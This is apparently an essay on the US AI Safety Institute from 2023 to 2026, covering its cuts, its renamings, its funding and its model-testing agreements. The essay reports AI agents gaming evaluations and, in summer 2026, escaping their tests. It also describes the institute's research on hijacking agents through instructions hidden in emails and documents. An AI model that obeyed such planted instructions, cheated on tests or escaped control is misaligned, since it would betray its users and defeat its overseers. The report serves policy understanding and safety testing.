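Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, presented the plan at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. She said the institute would evaluate known and emerging risks from frontier models and partner with its British counterpart, as Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute* reported. The next day NIST (2023) invited organisations to join a consortium to help develop ways of testing AI, and more than 280 eventually did. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta, but not Elon Musk's companies xAI and Tesla.

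The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST to support the work Biden's order had assigned it, according to the department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. Raimondo chose Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director. No law established the institute, so a later president or Commerce Secretary could change it without Congress. But it was part of NIST, which Congress had created and funded every year, and revoking the order did not close it.

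The institute's most useful assets came from agreements rather than from the order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their models before release. That November the institute formed and chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members, which included the Defense Department and its National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce let a dozen or so testers consult experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

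Trump's repeal of the order did end the companies' duty to report risky training runs and test results. Without that duty, the American institute depended on the companies' goodwill, as the British one always had.

### The cuts that were reported in February

The institute lost its leaders within weeks. Laurie Locascio left NIST at the start of the year, and Kelly announced her departure in early February. The institute also took no part in the Paris summit that month.

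On 19 February Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The dismissals were part of wider cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Musk's cost-cutting team, and targeted employees still on probation, which usually lasts a year in American agencies. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, wrote that the plan might end the institute. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI.

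Those reports described a plan. Shortly before the renaming in June, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that the institute had "narrowly" avoided major DOGE cuts. Axios did not say how many people had left, so the figure of 500 does not show how many the institute lost. The institute had about a dozen staff in 2024, so it could have lost a good deal of expertise through a few resignations.

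Other evidence suggests that the institute kept working. In the same month as the threatened dismissals, it announced a research partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests for AI models. Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had called NIST "an essential hub of knowledge" at his confirmation hearing. He favoured voluntary standards like those NIST had developed for cybersecurity, and the institute suited that approach.

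### Lutnick's new mission

The Axios report gave the planned name as the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. The name Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did not include "safety". In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would no longer be limited by such standards.

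The complaint was not very accurate, since the institute had no power to regulate and its guidelines were voluntary. The duties listed below it were more moderate. The institute would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and coordinate with the security agencies. Lutnick also made it the industry's main government contact for testing, which arguably raised its standing.

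| Subject | American institute from June 2025 | British institute from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | The same, along with fraud and child abuse images |
| Loss of human control | Not named | Still in the remit |
| Foreign models | Capabilities, back doors and foreign influence in "adversary" systems | Models from any country |
| Bias | Not named | Outside the remit |
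| Foreign regulation | A duty to guard against "burdensome" rules | No comparable duty |

Lutnick told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. This phrase may have mattered more than the new name. Testers can demonstrate that a model answers questions about chemistry, but in 2025 it was harder to demonstrate that an AI system would escape its developers' control. Lutnick did not forbid work on loss of control, but he gave the institute little encouragement to prioritise it.

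The institute's instructions on foreign AI were more specific. It would assess how capable American and rival systems were and who was adopting them, and look for hidden weaknesses that a hostile government might exploit. Britain had widened its own testing a few months earlier, but the American purpose was openly competitive. Lutnick wanted the institute to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

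MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said the institute's core mission had continued and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. The group wanted Congress to keep funding the institute, so it had reason to stress continuity. Its claim fits the institute's testing work but not its wider purpose, which under Biden was to make AI safer. From June 2025 the institute also had to help American companies win customers and resist foreign rules.

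### What the institute tested

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 recommendations, over 25 of which named NIST. The plan supported the government's testing of frontier models. Under the plan, NIST would also check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

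By March 2026 the institute had published two reports on DeepSeek, one of them about how its models repeated Chinese government narratives, according to slides NIST (2026) presented to an advisory committee. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. Its next named evaluation covered GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. All of these are Chinese models with public weights, so the institute needed no permission to test them and could publish the results without upsetting an American company.

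The institute also studied agents, AI systems that use software to carry out tasks. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an email or document it reads. The institute built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tested whether agents would follow such instructions. It published its first experiments in January 2025, the month Trump took office, and continued the work afterwards. It later built an automated system that repeatedly altered attacks and kept the more successful ones, to measure how much effort it took to break each model. NIST claimed that Chinese models were much easier to break than American ones.

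Another study examined how agents cheat on tests. This is a problem for every evaluation, because a model that finds the answers without doing the task will look more capable than it is. The institute also drafted guidelines for running automated evaluations and reviewed ways of monitoring models after release.

Its tests of American models are harder to judge. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It gave the companies the results in confidence so that they could improve their safeguards. The institute was therefore more open about Chinese models than about American ones. Readers cannot tell whether the results caused any developer to delay a release, which is also unclear from the British institute's published work.

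### More access to companies

That NIST announcement, on 5 May 2026, also covered new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institute had renegotiated its existing agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. xAI was the most surprising signatory, because it had stayed out of the 2023 consortium and its owner had led the cost-cutting that threatened the institute.

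The agreements let the institute's testers examine models before and after release, and the companies waived the terms of service that forbid users to try to break a model's safeguards. Developers often supplied versions with those safeguards reduced or removed, which let testers measure what a model could do rather than how reliably it refused.

The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings, so American testers could ask more direct questions than British testers could under Sunak. NIST did not say how many classified tests had taken place.

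Despite these gains, the companies could still refuse, and the government could not penalize them for it. The institute had also promised to serve as the industry's main contact, a role that could make it reluctant to embarrass the companies it tested.

In a notice of 29 May, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it had founded with the institute, the NIST AI Consortium, and put more emphasis on innovation and on promoting American technology. FedScoop saw this as part of a trend away from safety. The new name and goals support that view, but NIST also said it was "restarting" a new version of the consortium's group on chemical and biological security. Another of the six groups would work with an intelligence research agency on bias, misinformation and leaks of sensitive information from language models. The administration had asked NIST to drop misinformation from its general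 guidance, but it was still prepared to study the problem when intelligence analysts relied on the models.

The consortium had been fairly quiet before then. In an FAQ for prospective members, NIST (2026) said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. The consortium had kept its membership, which was over 290 organisations by March, but its work had probably slowed.

### Money and directors

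The institute received more duties but little more money. Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for the 2026 financial year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. That was $392 million more than the year before and $492 million more than Trump had requested. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, but kept the institute's funding limit at $10 million, about half of one per cent of NIST's budget.

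Senior Republicans thought the institute needed more funding. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a House committee that it could "certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That spring, a group of House members asked for full funding of NIST's AI work in the 2027 budget, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

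On 25 June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to establish the institute by law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. Even if it passed, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate budget bill.

Leadership turnover was a more immediate problem. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the institute and dismissed him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, presumably Chris Fall, whom NIST named director in May, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also serving as the institute's acting director. Three changes in one year were a serious risk for an agency that had five company agreements to manage and staff whom other employers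 would like to hire.

### The incidents of 2026

On 2 June, before the summer's worst incidents, Trump signed an order that was the first of the White House's new measures. It told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the order explicitly did not permit compulsory licensing or approval. The institute had a role in the framework, so Trump had effectively adopted a version of the testing that Biden's officials had arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic.

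After AI agents escaped from their tests that summer, the institute could no longer leave loss of control off its list of demonstrable risks as a remote possibility. The incidents ought to have strengthened its case for money and staff. But by August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News. OpenAI was also asking policymakers for more money and support for the institute.

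No one has publicly explained the silence. The gap in leadership may have slowed the work, or officials may have become more cautious about releasing results. In late November, the evaluation of GLM-5.2 was still the newest on NIST's website. Some work with outside partners did reach the public. At the end of October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the institute to test how models handle requests that could have good or bad purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale found that models usually answered such questions even when they recognised the possible danger. The best models were right about 67 per cent of the time.

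Trump responded to the incidents mostly with new arrangements centred on the White House. On 29 September he hosted AI executives, whose companies promised to evaluate their own models and hire outside auditors. ABC News noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor those promises. After the meeting he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). The institute then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

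This second renaming changed almost nothing else. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is Lutnick's list from June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits. The new "Super Intelligence Force" could affect the institute more. Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge and gave the group 120 days to recommend what the government should do. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Several of these were already part of the institute's work.

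The White House was also taking more control of the institute itself. In about April, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage it. On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move. By 8 November, the arrangement was still informal. Two former officials told the Associated Press that institute staff had been asked to report to an office of the White House, which did not answer specific questions about it.

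Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more influence and money. Both are possible, but the evidence better supports the critics, since in November the institute's budget was still $10 million and its reports had not resumed.

### What survived, and why

The agreements with companies survived best. The institute had made them separately from Biden's order, so revoking the order did not cancel them. The companies also had reasons to continue, because, as in Britain, they got expert help from testers who could not stop a release, and they now had one office to deal with. The institute also kept its agreement with the British institute, and NIST listed that agreement among its partnerships in March 2026.

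The institute's security work won it supporters outside the AI debate. TRAINS grew to include more than ten agencies by May 2026. Officials who wanted to know whether a model could help someone attack a power station found the testers useful, whatever they thought of Biden's views on AI safety. Testing Chinese models gave Republicans another reason to keep the institute. But security agencies could also replace it. On 10 November Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a House bill that would require government reviews before release. The NSA would conduct the reviews, and the Commerce Department would write the regulations.

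Republicans and Democrats both supported a permanent institute, but their support brought it little money. Congress also rejected Trump's proposed cut to the overall budget of NIST, the institute's parent agency. The separation of powers that had limited Biden's spending on the institute therefore helped protect NIST from Trump. Starmer's ministers faced no comparable check but still funded the British institute.

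The evidence is weakest on staff skills. The institute must have kept or hired enough skilled people to run more than 40 evaluations and build its own testing tools, but published figures do not show how many of Kelly's team remained, and ABC News mentions departures without giving a number. A change of president can more easily break up a small team than end agreements or mailing lists.

Both the British and American institutes lost the word "safety" from their names, kept their work on weapons and cyberattacks, and moved closer to the head of government in 2026. The British institute, however, kept publishing that year. The American institute had broader permission to test AI on secret subjects than the British one had under Sunak, but a fraction of the money and no permanent director.

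In November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, which take office in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. They also report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was considering going ahead with a separate AI bill without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Chuck Schumer, who had claimed credit for the institute's first $10 million, will lead the new Senate majority.
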